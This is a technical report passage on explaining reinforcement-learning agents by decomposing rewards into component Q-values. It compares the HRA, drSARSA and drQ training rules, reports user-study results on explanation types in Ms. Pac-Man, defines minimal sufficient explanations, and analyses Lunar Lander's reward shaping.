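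Both routes describe the rewards the policy will collect, but the DQN chose its actions using its own Q-values, which can be wrong. Suppose the DQN had learned a Q-value of 5 for going faster because it met too many crashes in training. The component values would still add up to 12.14, and no column would show the 7.14 difference or that the DQN had overestimated the risk of crashing. A developer should therefore compare the total with the DQN's own Q-value before showing the parts to anyone. A large gap means that the chart explains the agent's choice poorly, though it may also reveal a mistake worth fixing. The comparison only works if both values are in the same units. If the DQN was trained on rewards clipped to 1 or −1, clipping each part separately doesn't make the units match. For example, parts of 5 and −3 total 2, which clips to 1, but the clipped parts add up to 0.

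A developer who wants to split the agent's own Q-values into parts has to collect those parts during training. Yau and colleagues do this for future states. With each Q-value, they store the expected number of future visits to each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. They update these counts on the same steps as the Q-values, without affecting what the agent learns. If both tables start at zero and each state-action pair has a fixed reward, multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the agent's Q-value throughout training, including any error in it. Using only the rewards of one type would give that type's share. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, which start from random weights, and the method cannot be applied to an agent that has already finished training.

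### Testing the additions on people

The Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues compared three of these types of explanation with a simple baseline. Each of the 100 participants saw four explanations of each type and tried to identify which of the four goals the agent had, so a random guess had a 25 per cent chance of being right.

| Explanation | Correct | Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 |
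|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants did clearly better than guessing on all four goals only when they saw clips. Forty-four participants identified at least three of the four goals correctly from clips, compared with nine or fewer with any other explanation. Accuracy with clips still ranged from 69.3 per cent for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts to 40.5 per cent for the one that ate dots. People mostly mistook the dot-eater for the hunter, which is understandable because the two behave similarly, as an agent that eats dots will also run into pills.

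The forecasts, shown as a chart with a written summary, worked well for only one goal. Participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, because its expected rewards were negative. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30 per cent. To tell those apart, participants would have had to work out which goal fitted the size and frequency of the rewards, because the forecasts did not show what the rewards were for.

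The sentence about the next action also had one good result, with 46.5 per cent of answers correct for the surviving agent. But participants chose "survive" for 36 per cent of all the sentences they saw, whatever the true goal, and rarely chose pills and ghosts. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to stay alive or eat dots. That preference probably produced some of the correct answers.

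With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, when the agent was trying to lose a life, the most common answer was eating dots, chosen 37 times out of 100. Overall accuracy was close enough to 25 per cent that participants could have been guessing, but their errors had a pattern. Towers and colleagues think that, for a given goal, the parts of the screen that matter to people differ from those that matter to the networks, so a person who reads the map in the natural way picks the wrong goal.

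Participants seldom realised how badly they were doing. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24 per cent of those 188 were right. With the sentences, 21 per cent of the 48 very confident answers were right. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only for the clips, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for unconfident answers to 60 per cent for very confident ones. Five very unconfident answers about the clips were right even more often, but five are too few to draw a conclusion from.

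The ratings of whole methods were no more reliable, and would have misled a developer who used them to rank the methods. Participants rated the sentences almost as high for understanding as the clips, but were right about half as often with the sentences. They rated the forecasts lowest on understanding, ease and confidence, but their answers with forecasts were the second most accurate, ahead of those with the sentences or the maps.

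Participants answered only four questions per method, so one slip changes a participant's score for that method by 25 percentage points. Towers and colleagues say they would ask more questions next time and add attention checks, since they tested comprehension at the start but did not check that people kept reading carefully. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. The agents also sometimes played badly for their own goals, which would mislead anyone trying to infer a goal from behaviour. The researchers invented the clips and forecasts themselves, and identifying a goal suits methods that show the future. A saliency map might do better on a question about what the agent had noticed.

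The study did not test reward bars. This task would have been a poor test of them because the agents differed in what earned them reward, so a bar labeled "dots" would have revealed the answer.

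## Training an agent with a separate value for each type of reward

A developer who is willing to train or retrain the agent can keep the reward types separate. At every step, the simulation gives the agent a list of named rewards instead of their total, and the agent learns a component value for each name. The agent still chooses actions by the total of these values, so the component values shown to a user are the numbers the agent added up to make its choice. The training rule determines whether they also predict the rewards the agent will go on to collect.

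### Why the parts add up to the Q-value

At step t the agent receives a reward vector, with one entry r_t,c for each reward type c, and the entries add up to the scalar reward r_t. For the Fast and Furious car, with the types speeding up, changing lanes and crashing, a step on which it speeds up gives (8, 0, 0) and a crash gives (0, 0, −3). The component value Q_c(s, a) is the discounted sum of the type-c entries alone. For any fixed policy,

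Q(s, a) = E[Σ_t γᵗ⁻¹ r_t] = E[Σ_t γᵗ⁻¹ Σ_c r_t,c]

= Σ_c E[Σ_t γᵗ⁻¹ r_t,c] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

The first line replaces each reward with the sum of its parts. The second line uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The proof holds however complicated each part is, provided the simulation adds the parts together. Every component value must also use the same discount factor and be calculated for the same future actions.

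MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove a version in which each type of reward also has a weight. Each component value is multiplied by its weight, so a developer can change the weights and see how the current policy would score without retraining. In case A of the swerve example, swerving was worth 10 from the goal and −4 from crashes, and going straight was worth 5 and −1. If crashes counted double, swerving would score 2 and going straight 3. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that these scores still apply to the old policy. An agent retrained with the new weights might drive differently after this decision and earn different amounts of both types of reward.

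### One network with a head for each type

Septon and colleagues' highway agents have the usual design. The 25 input numbers pass through two shared layers of 256 units each. The network then splits into three heads, one for changing lanes, one for speeding up and one for moving to the right-most lane. The crash penalty has no head of its own. Each head outputs one value for each of the five actions, so the network produces 15 component values for every state. The agent takes the action whose three values have the highest sum. In their Pac-Man agents, the heads share only the layers that process the screen, and each reward type has its own layers after that.

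A head's output can be labelled with a type of reward, such as "changing lanes", only if the head was trained on that type of reward. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary DQN and a split-reward agent on the same network, which had ten heads and a final layer that summed them. For the DQN, they compared only the sum with a target. Many different sets of head outputs have the same sum, so this training does not tie any head to a particular reward. For the split-reward agent, they gave each head its own target, computed from its own type of reward.

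Learning a separate value for each type of reward predates deep learning, and the method was first used for purposes other than explanation. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. A central arbitrator added up the subagents' Q-values and chose the action with the highest total. Van Seijen and colleagues used separate values to speed up learning. In their maze task, the reward from one piece of fruit doesn't depend on most of the maze, so the network head that predicts it has a simpler function to learn.

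In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues used the same structure to explain an agent's decisions in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Their agent had 100 steps to collect fruit from fixed places on a grid while lightning struck at random, and a strike ended the game. They labelled nine types of reward, one for each of the eight fruits and one for lightning. The single Q-values showed that the agent preferred to move right, but not which fruit it was after or whether it was avoiding lightning. The component values showed that moving right had a higher expected reward from almost every fruit than moving down, and a smaller expected loss from lightning. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues asked which training rule gives component values suitable for explanations. Saulières counts ten works that explain agents through the rewards they expect, and names split rewards as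 a particular source of such explanations.

### Three rules for updating the parts

The methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues compared all move each component value part of the way towards a target of the same form:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate, r_c is the reward of type c that has just arrived and s′ is the next state. The methods differ only in the next action a′ that they put into the target.

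| Method | Next action a′ in the target for type c | Future that the component value describes |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The action with the highest Q_c(s′, a′) | The agent pursues type c and nothing else |
| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next in training | The agent keeps making random moves |
| drQ | The action with the highest total Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′) | The agent takes the greedy action every time |

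The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) of van Seijen and colleagues runs ordinary Q-learning separately on each type of reward. The value estimates for different types can therefore be based on different next actions, although the agent can take only one.

The rule behind drSARSA comes from Russell and Zimdars, and Erwig and colleagues also used it. SARSA is a later relative of Q-learning, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Its target uses the action the agent takes next, even if that is a random exploratory move. All the component values are therefore based on the same future actions, so they add up correctly. But they describe an agent that still explores, and developers usually switch exploration off after training.

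Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from an algorithm for teams of cooperating agents by treating each reward type as a member of the team. drQ adds up the component values for each action in the next state and finds the greedy action, which has the highest total. It uses that action in the target for every reward type.

The neural-network version, drDQN, changes an ordinary DQN in two places. The replay memory stores the reward vector instead of the total, and the training program calculates a separate loss for each head. For a batch of k stored steps, the loss for type c is

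L(θ_c) = Σ_i (y_c,i − Q_c(s_i, a_i; θ_c))²

y_c,i = r_c,i + γQ_c(s′_i, a⁺_i; θ′_c)

a⁺_i = the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′_i, a′; θ′_c)

Here θ_c are the weights that produce the values for type c, and θ′_c are their frozen copy in the target network. If the step ended the run, the target y_c,i is just r_c,i. Choosing a⁺_i separately for each head, as the action with the highest value in that head, would turn the method into HRA.

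### Treasure, gold or waiting

A problem with a single decision shows how the choice of a′ affects the learned values. An agent can take a treasure worth 15 or some gold worth 10, and either action ends the run. It can also wait, which earns nothing and leaves it where it was. The discount factor is 0.99, so the best policy is to take the treasure at once. Every method learns the right values for the two actions that end the run, but the methods learn different values for waiting.

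| Action and method | Treasure | Gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the treasure, any method | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Take the gold, any method | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, HRA | 14.85 | 9.90 | 24.75 |
| Wait, drSARSA | 14.33 | 0.34 | 14.67 |
| Wait, drQ | 14.85 | 0 | 14.85 |

Under HRA, the treasure value of waiting is 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, because the best next action for the treasure alone is to take it. The gold value of waiting is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, because the best next action for the gold alone is to take the gold. The total, 24.75, is higher than the value of either prize, so the agent waits. It faces the same three totals on every later step, so it keeps waiting and never collects either prize.

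drQ requires the same next action for both types of reward. Taking the treasure has the highest total, so the treasure value of waiting is 14.85 and the gold value is 0.99 × 0 = 0. This correctly makes waiting slightly worse than taking the treasure immediately.

For drSARSA, suppose the agent picks one of the three actions at random 10 per cent of the time. After waiting, it then has a 1 in 30 chance of taking the gold on the next step and the same chance of waiting again. The gold value G of waiting must satisfy

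G = 0.99 × (10/30 + G/30)

which gives 0.34. The agent chooses correctly, but anyone looking at its values for waiting would see a little gold that it will never collect once exploration is off. Participants in a user study of reward bars came across oddities of this kind.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analysed HRA's failure in general. HRA adds up the value of the best future for each type of reward, but the agent can follow only one future. The HRA total is therefore never lower than the best total the agent can get, and it is too high wherever the types call for different actions. Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if this overestimate makes staying there look better than any useful move. With two prizes worth r₁ and r₂, the agent waits for ever if the discount factor is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂),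 which here means greater than 0.6. Random tie-breaking doesn't help, because waiting has a higher total than any other action.

Attractors also occur in ordinary mazes. Suppose an agent has a wall to the south and a fruit worth 1 two steps away in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, HRA gives a total of 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36 for each of these moves, but 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 for walking into the wall. The agent therefore keeps walking into the wall.

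Laroche and colleagues observed the same behaviour in Pac-Boy, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man with two ghosts and up to 75 fruits. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent trained with HRA's rule went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came near. With 0.4 it played almost perfectly, because it mainly pursued the closest fruit. A developer can thus sometimes avoid attractors by lowering the discount factor, but this makes distant rewards so small that random noise can hide them. In a test with noise, drQ's rule with a discount factor of 0.9 beat HRA's with 0.4, even when the noise in drQ's rewards had a hundred times the variance. Lowering the discount factor also doesn't correct the component values. With a discount factor of 0.5, HRA would take the treasure but would still show 5 of gold for waiting.

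Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a target that averages over all the next actions, as if the agent moved at random from then on. In the treasure example, waiting then has a treasure value of 7.4 and a gold value of 4.9, for a total of 12.3, so the agent takes the treasure. The values add up properly because every reward type assumes the same random future, but they describe an agent that nobody intends to run. They also overstate danger. Laroche and colleagues point out that an agent using these values would avoid crossing a bridge, because it would probably fall off if it moved at random.

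### What the theorem about drQ covers

Adding up the drQ updates for all the types gives

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

which is ordinary Q-learning on the scalar reward, as Laroche and colleagues also show. If a drQ table and a scalar table start with the same totals and go through the same steps, their totals stay equal throughout training. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the best policy therefore applies to drQ's totals without any change.

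The argument that the total value converges does not apply to the component values. The target for each component value, such as the one for gold, depends on an action that all the component values select together, and early in training that action may change from one update to the next. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that every component value nevertheless converges, with probability 1, to its correct value under the optimal policy. After a finite number of updates, the totals have settled enough that the greedy actions stop changing. From then on, each component value is an estimate for a fixed policy, and repeated updates shrink its error.

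The agent learns the correct values under the standard conditions for Q-learning. It must keep trying every action in every state forever, and the learning rate must shrink, but slowly enough that the agent can still correct early mistakes. Real training runs end, so in practice the values are only close to correct.

The theorem also assumes there is only one optimal policy. Suppose the treasure and the gold were both worth 10. Waiting would have a total value of 9.9, but this could be all treasure or all gold, depending on how the agent breaks the tie. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use drQ's choice of next action to learn the full range of possible returns of each type. They prove that all the parts converge if the policy is fixed. For a policy that changes during learning, they prove convergence only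 for the expected total, which ties don't affect.

A more important limit for the agents in this report's examples is that the theorem covers only values stored in a table. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the output for other states, and each head's updates change the layers it shares with the other heads. There is no proof that drDQN's component values converge to the right ones, and there is none for the Q-values of an ordinary DQN either.

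Each component value must also depend on the full state. This rules out a restriction that helped make HRA fast, in which van Seijen and colleagues gave each head only the information relevant to its own reward. Under drQ, the value of one fruit depends on whether the agent will go and get it, and that depends on the other fruits and the ghosts. A head without this information cannot predict the greedy action. Laroche and colleagues used drQ's rule with restricted heads in Pac-Boy. Training always converged and the agent scored close to the best possible, but it struggled to collect the last few fruits.

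### Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules on a small grid called Cliffworld, where they could calculate the correct component values exactly. The grid contains cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. Gold is worth 10, a cliff −10, and the treasures 1 and 15. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the run, but picking up gold does not. The best policy is to walk around the cliffs to the larger treasure without meeting the monster.

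They trained drDQN, HRA and a neural-network version of drSARSA with a discount factor of 0.99, and reduced the share of random moves from 90 to 10 per cent. The network for each reward type had one input per cell and no hidden layer, so it was equivalent to a table with an entry for every cell and action. The experiment therefore stayed close to the conditions of the theorem and provides little evidence about deep networks.

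At intervals during training, the researchers used the rules of the grid to calculate the true component values of each agent's current greedy policy. They measured error as the average absolute difference between these values and the ones the agent had learned. Over five runs, drDQN and drSARSA both learned the best policy, and their average error fell to nearly zero. HRA did not learn the best policy, and its error stayed large. It also failed to land the spacecraft in the researchers' Lunar Lander experiment.

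The component values showed what had gone wrong, which a developer would have had trouble finding from the totals alone. In the cell just below the larger treasure, the HRA agent moved right, hit the wall and stayed there until the run timed out. Its treasure values were similar to those of the other agents, but it also predicted gold for each of the three moves that did not end the run. The gold head had learned that the agent could still fetch the gold among the cliffs after bumping into the wall, whereas taking the treasure would end the run. The treasure head had learned that the treasure would still be there as well. This is the same problem as in the treasure-and-gold example.

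Exploration did little harm in this test. The errors of drSARSA were small even though the researchers compared its values with those of a policy that never explores. However, the average error over the whole grid can be small even when the value in a particular cell is wrong, and exploration should have a larger effect where a single random move can do a lot of damage, such as at the edge of a cliff.

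### Two senses of a faithful explanation

Septon and colleagues argue that component values, unlike saliency maps, represent an agent's decision model faithfully because the agent learns them in training and uses them to choose actions. The values do determine the choice, but a reader of reward bars is likely to assume that they also predict how much of each reward the agent will get. They may not do so for these agents, which used HRA's rule. Under that rule, each head's value is calculated from that head's own best next action, which may differ from the one the agent takes.

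An explanation is faithful to the choice if it shows the quantities the agent combined to select its action. It is faithful as a forecast if it shows what the agent will receive on average. In the treasure example, the HRA agent's bars for waiting are 14.85 and 9.9. The agent added these numbers to choose its action, so they correctly explain why it waits. As a forecast, they are too high by a total of 24.75, because the agent will receive nothing.

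| Source of the bars | Does the agent add them up to choose? | Whose future do they estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Second network trained on a frozen DQN | No | The greedy agent's |
| HRA | Yes | A different imaginary agent's for each type |
| drSARSA | Yes | The agent's with random exploration |
| drQ and drDQN | Yes | The greedy agent's |

Which sense matters depends on the reader. A developer looking for a fault needs the numbers that caused the choice, whether or not they are accurate, and HRA's bars were useful for this in Cliffworld. A passenger who sees a small bar for crashes will think it describes the journey. But once HRA has fully learned its values, each bar shows the best result that any policy could achieve for that type of reward alone. The bar for a penalty then shows the expected loss for an agent that tries only to avoid that penalty, which may be far less than the loss for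 this agent, which also pursues other rewards.

Using drQ's rule removes this systematic error, but a neural network's estimates can still be inaccurate. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the component values of an agent landing a simulated spacecraft with the rewards that followed. The agent was an actor-critic, which has one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value, and all its component values described the same policy. Most of these values matched the later rewards well, but the value for a successful landing did not. The simulator gave that reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's inputs stayed constant during the wait. The network therefore had no information about how soon the reward would come, and its prediction stayed flat. The predictions improved after the researchers added an input that measured how long the craft had been still.

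The researchers found another error without needing any comparison. A crash could only lose reward, but once the agent had learned to land, its crash value drifted above and below zero. A positive crash value would make no sense to a user, but it would not have been visible in a scalar Q-value, which gives only the total. They added a constraint that kept the crash value negative, which made the predictions easier to read and didn't change the agent's performance. They caution that component values are the agent's estimates, and that people should not treat them as the truth when making real decisions.

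### The cost in performance

Splitting the reward with drQ doesn't reduce performance when the values are stored in a table, because the separate values add up to the same totals as in ordinary Q-learning. A neural network has to fit several functions instead of one, and experiments are needed to find out whether this helps or hurts performance.

In their highway simulation, Septon and colleagues trained one agent with a single head and another with three, for 2,000 episodes each. They gave equal rewards for speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane, and scaled the parts so that the totals were comparable. The average reward was 38 with one head and 39 with three, and they concluded that splitting the reward did no harm. This is modest evidence because they give a single average for each agent and don't report how much the result varies between training runs. The test also used HRA's rule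 in a simple task, so it doesn't show how drDQN would affect performance in a harder one.

Other experiments with HRA found gains. Van Seijen and colleagues had an agent collect five fruits on a 10-by-10 grid, with a separate reward for each of the ten places where a fruit could appear. It learned clearly faster than a DQN with the same network. In Ms. Pac-Man, their agent scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. But besides splitting the reward, the researchers gave the Ms. Pac-Man agent the position of every object, built nearly 1,800 separate value functions for reaching places on the maps, and added special heads to encourage exploration. In both games, the best results came from component values calculated as if the agent's future moves would be random. These results are good evidence that splitting a problem can make it easier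 to learn, but such an agent's component values would be poor forecasts to show a user.

Laroche and colleagues isolated one reason for the faster learning. Without using trial and error, they trained networks to reproduce known values for a fruit-collecting task from 1,000 examples. The networks learned HRA's values more easily than the true optimal values, which depend on the best order for visiting all the fruits. They learned HRA's values faster still as separate parts. Some of HRA's speed therefore comes from the simplification that makes its forecasts wrong. Because drQ keeps the true values as its target, it may not get the same benefit.

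Zhang and colleagues' experiments on six Atari games suggest that giving an agent each type of reward separately does not reliably raise its scores. Their split-reward method matched or beat HRA in all six games, but in several it did no better than a similar method that received only the total reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They added component values to soft actor-critic, a widely used method for continuous actions such as engine thrust, and tested it on eight control tasks with ten training runs each. The straightforward version did significantly worse than the original, which learns a single value for the total reward, and they traced the drop in performance to two causes.

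One problem was specific to the method, which trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. The straightforward version took the lower estimate separately for each part. Suppose one network splits a value of 6 into 10 and −4, and the other splits it into 7 and −1. Taking the lower of each part gives 7 and −4, a total of 3, although both networks' totals are 6. The fix is to use all the parts from the network with the lower total.

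The other cause, which could also affect a drDQN, is that heads sharing layers can push the same weights in opposite directions, and a reward type with large errors can dominate the updates. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, rare early endings caused such large errors that the split agent did worse than the others even after the first correction. The researchers added an existing technique, conflict-averse gradient descent, which adjusts each update so that even the head it helps least still improves. With both corrections, the split agent slightly outperformed the scalar one across the eight tasks, though its scores varied more. The researchers used the settings published for the scalar method throughout, so further tuning might have improved the split agent's results.

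## From component values to an explanation of one choice

A drDQN agent with five actions and five types of reward computes 25 component values for every decision, and few users would want to read them all. To shorten the list, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's values from another's, then keep only the differences needed to show which action the agent values more.

### Reward bars and the reward difference explanation

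Suppose a car is behind a lorry that keeps braking without warning. Its agent receives separate rewards for progress, safety, being in the lane its route needs, fuel and comfort. Safety, fuel and comfort are penalties, so their component values are never positive. With invented values, two of the actions compare as follows:

| | Progress | Safety | Lane | Fuel | Comfort | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
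| Overtake | 20 | −2 | 1 | −9.5 | −1.5 | 8 |
| Stay behind | 15 | −5 | 0 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Difference | +5 | +3 | +1 | −5.5 | −0.5 | +3 |

The first two rows, drawn as bar charts, are the reward bars of the two actions. Progress is the longest bar in both, but the car would earn 15 of the 20 even if it stayed behind the lorry, so a passenger who judged by length might overestimate how much progress affected the choice. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, a component can be large and still have little influence on a decision if its value is nearly the same for every action.

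The third row is a reward difference explanation. To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s, a program calculates for each reward type c

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

The differences add up to the gap between the two Q-values, here 3, so they fully account for the agent's preference. Positive differences favor a₁ and negative ones favor a₂. For a penalty, a positive difference means a smaller expected loss, so the +3 for safety means that the expected loss from accidents is 3 smaller if the car overtakes. The same subtraction distinguished the two swerving cars that had identical Q-values.

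A reward difference explanation compares the chosen action with one alternative. The car behind the lorry could also have braked, and comparing its choice with braking would have given different reasons. Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface that lets a developer step through a recorded run, pick any two actions in a state and see their differences. A passenger's question often implies the alternative, as in "why didn't it stay behind?" When it does not, the action with the second-highest Q-value is a natural choice.

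### The minimal sufficient explanation

With eight or ten types of reward, even the differences can be too many to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, made up of the critical advantages of a₁ (MSX⁺) and its critical disadvantages (MSX⁻).

The program first adds up the sizes of all the disadvantages:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, over the types with Δ_c < 0.

For the car, d = 5.5 + 0.5 = 6. MSX⁺ is the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d. Progress alone is only 5, but progress and safety sum to 8, so MSX⁺ consists of these two.

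The program can find this set greedily, by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their total exceeds d. No other set of the same size has a larger sum, so if the two largest advantages don't exceed d together, no other pair does. The procedure always ends, because the advantages of the action with the higher Q-value add up to more than its disadvantages.

MSX⁻ shows why the smaller advantages in the set are needed. The program removes the smallest one and adds up the rest:

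v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, over the types in MSX⁺.

For the car, v = 8 − 3 = 5. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose sizes add up to more than v, and the program finds it by the same greedy method. Fuel is enough, at 5.5. The explanation therefore contains three of the five reasons: progress and safety for overtaking, and fuel against it. In words, it could read:

"The car overtook because it expected to make better progress and run less risk of an accident. Together, these outweighed the extra fuel."

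The sentence needs the word "together" because neither advantage alone is larger than the fuel cost. It omits comfort, but the program counted comfort in d, so the two advantages outweigh comfort as well. If the user also sees the numbers, the developer should add the overall margin. Otherwise the user will calculate 8 − 5.5 = 2.5, when the true margin is 3.

Juozapaitis and colleagues describe MSX⁻ as showing that every advantage in MSX⁺ is necessary. Here, "necessary" means that the short argument would fail without that advantage, not that the agent would have chosen another action. Suppose the lane difference had been +2. The program would still select progress, safety and fuel, but without the safety difference the rest would add up to 5 + 2 − 6 = 1, and the car would still overtake. A developer should do this sum before telling a passenger that the car would have stayed behind without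 the safety advantage.

A program needs to handle some cases separately. If a₁ is better for every type of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty to show that the agent expects a₁ to be better in all respects. The formula would instead return the largest advantage, because the empty set's sum of 0 does not exceed d, which is also 0. An exact tie can also leave MSX⁻ without a solution. For example, with differences of +2, +2 and −2, v is 2, and the only disadvantage equals v but does not exceed it. Learned values will hardly ever tie like this. A more common problem is that every reason is needed, which makes the short explanation as long as the full one.

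Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a similar explanation in 2009 for a different kind of planning problem. According to Juozapaitis and colleagues, Khan and colleagues assume that every reason left out has the lowest possible value, which makes the explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the disadvantages the agent predicts, since its preference depends on those.

### What the differences revealed in Lunar Lander

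Juozapaitis and colleagues tried these explanations on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent guides a spacecraft to a landing pad. At each step, the agent fires the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. The reward is 100 for a safe landing and -100 for a crash. Each step of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3, and each step of firing a side engine subtracts 0.03.

An untrained agent seldom lands, so these rewards would give it little guidance. The simulation therefore adds shaping rewards to guide learning. The craft earns them by moving closer to the pad, slowing down, levelling out and touching the ground with its legs. Juozapaitis and colleagues gave each of these four its own type, making eight reward types in total with crashing, landing and the two kinds of fuel.

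Their drDQN agent learned to land consistently. In one state near the pad, they asked why it preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing. They thought avoiding a crash should matter most, but the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad. They found the same pattern at other decision points and in a drSARSA agent. The rewards that defined the task hardly affected the decisions.

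MacGlashan and colleagues found something similar in a version of the game with continuous engine thrust. They measured a component's influence by how much the agent's preferred action would shift if that component were missing. Over ten runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large average influence to the end of training, while the crash penalty's influence started high and then fell. They took this as a sign that the agent might be relying too heavily on shaping.

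*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) applies minimal sufficient explanations to another Lunar Lander agent, which predicts features of its future, such as speed and landing, and computes its Q-values from them. In one state, the prediction about landing was enough to explain why the agent preferred the main engine to the left one.

The agent that Juozapaitis and colleagues trained with HRA flew out of the frame or toppled over instead of landing. Shortly before one crash, it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine. The differences in component values showed that it predicted smaller penalties for fuel, speed and instability if it did nothing. The researchers concluded that the agent was ending the run quickly to avoid these penalties.

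HRA's training rule suggests a slightly different explanation. The crash head is trained as if the agent will choose every later action only to avoid a crash. As long as a crash is still avoidable, this head gives nearly the same value to firing the engine now and to waiting, so the small penalties determine the choice. The agent can keep putting off the burn until it is too late. The fuel head is trained as if the agent will burn no more fuel, so on this account the agent does not crash in order to avoid future fuel penalties.

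The HRA agent also had very large positive values for reward types that Juozapaitis and colleagues expected to be only penalties, such as speed. They traced these values to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam can push a value slightly above zero. Later targets include that value, so the error can grow. With their discount factor of 0.99, for example, an upward error of 0.1 in every target could build up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

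Speed is a doubtful example of this error, however. In the game's standard source code, *lunar_lander.py*, the craft loses reward when it speeds up and gains reward when it slows down. Unless the researchers' modified simulator worked differently, a fast craft that is about to brake should have a positive speed value, though perhaps not a huge one. Fuel and crashes never earn a positive reward, so a positive value for either is certainly wrong. A developer needs to check the reward code before deciding that a bar's sign is impossible.

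### Why textbook shaping would give a difference of zero

In the standard theory of shaping, the bars for shaping rewards could not dominate a choice, because they would be the same for every action. The theory comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

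F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and that any other form of extra reward may change it unless the developer knows more about the problem.

If the shaping reward has its own type, its component value is

Q_F(s, a) = E[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term. If the potential is zero in any state that ends the run, nothing is left over at the end, and

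Q_F(s, a) = −Φ(s).

The action a does not appear in the result, so all actions in a state have the same shaping value, and the difference between any two is zero. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, Klassen (2016) notes that this holds for any policy. The correct shaping value therefore does not depend on which next actions the training rule assumes.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and the current state have a potential of −20. One action leads to a state with a potential of −10, and the run ends on the next step. The shaping rewards are 0.9 × (−10) + 20 = 11 and then 10, so their discounted sum is 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. Another action leads to a state with a potential of −30, and the run again ends on the next step. The shaping rewards are −7 and then 30, so their discounted sum is −7 + 0.9 × 30 = 20. The shaping component therefore has the same value for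 both actions, even though the first action's immediate shaping reward is much higher (11 compared with −7).

Potential-based shaping rewards still affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2011) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent trained with these rewards makes the same updates to its Q-values as one trained without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s), the potential of each state s. Shaping thus gives the agent a head start, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much it helps depends on the initial Q-values and the other rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy requires the potential to stay the same throughout training.

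### Lunar Lander's shaping has a different form

The code of Lunar Lander does calculate a potential:

Φ = −100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 for each leg on the ground.

The shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor. On the last step of a run, the code also replaces the whole reward with 100 or −100, so the craft never receives the final shaping reward that would bring its potential to zero.

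Both departures make the shaping value depend on the action. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, divide the textbook reward into a progress term, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a second term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). Lunar Lander pays only the progress term. If s_n is the last state before the final step, its shaping rewards add up to

−Φ(s) + γⁿΦ(s_n) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹Φ(s_n)].

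Only the first term is the same for every action. The second depends on the craft's condition just before the end, and the third depends on its distance, speed and tilt along the way.

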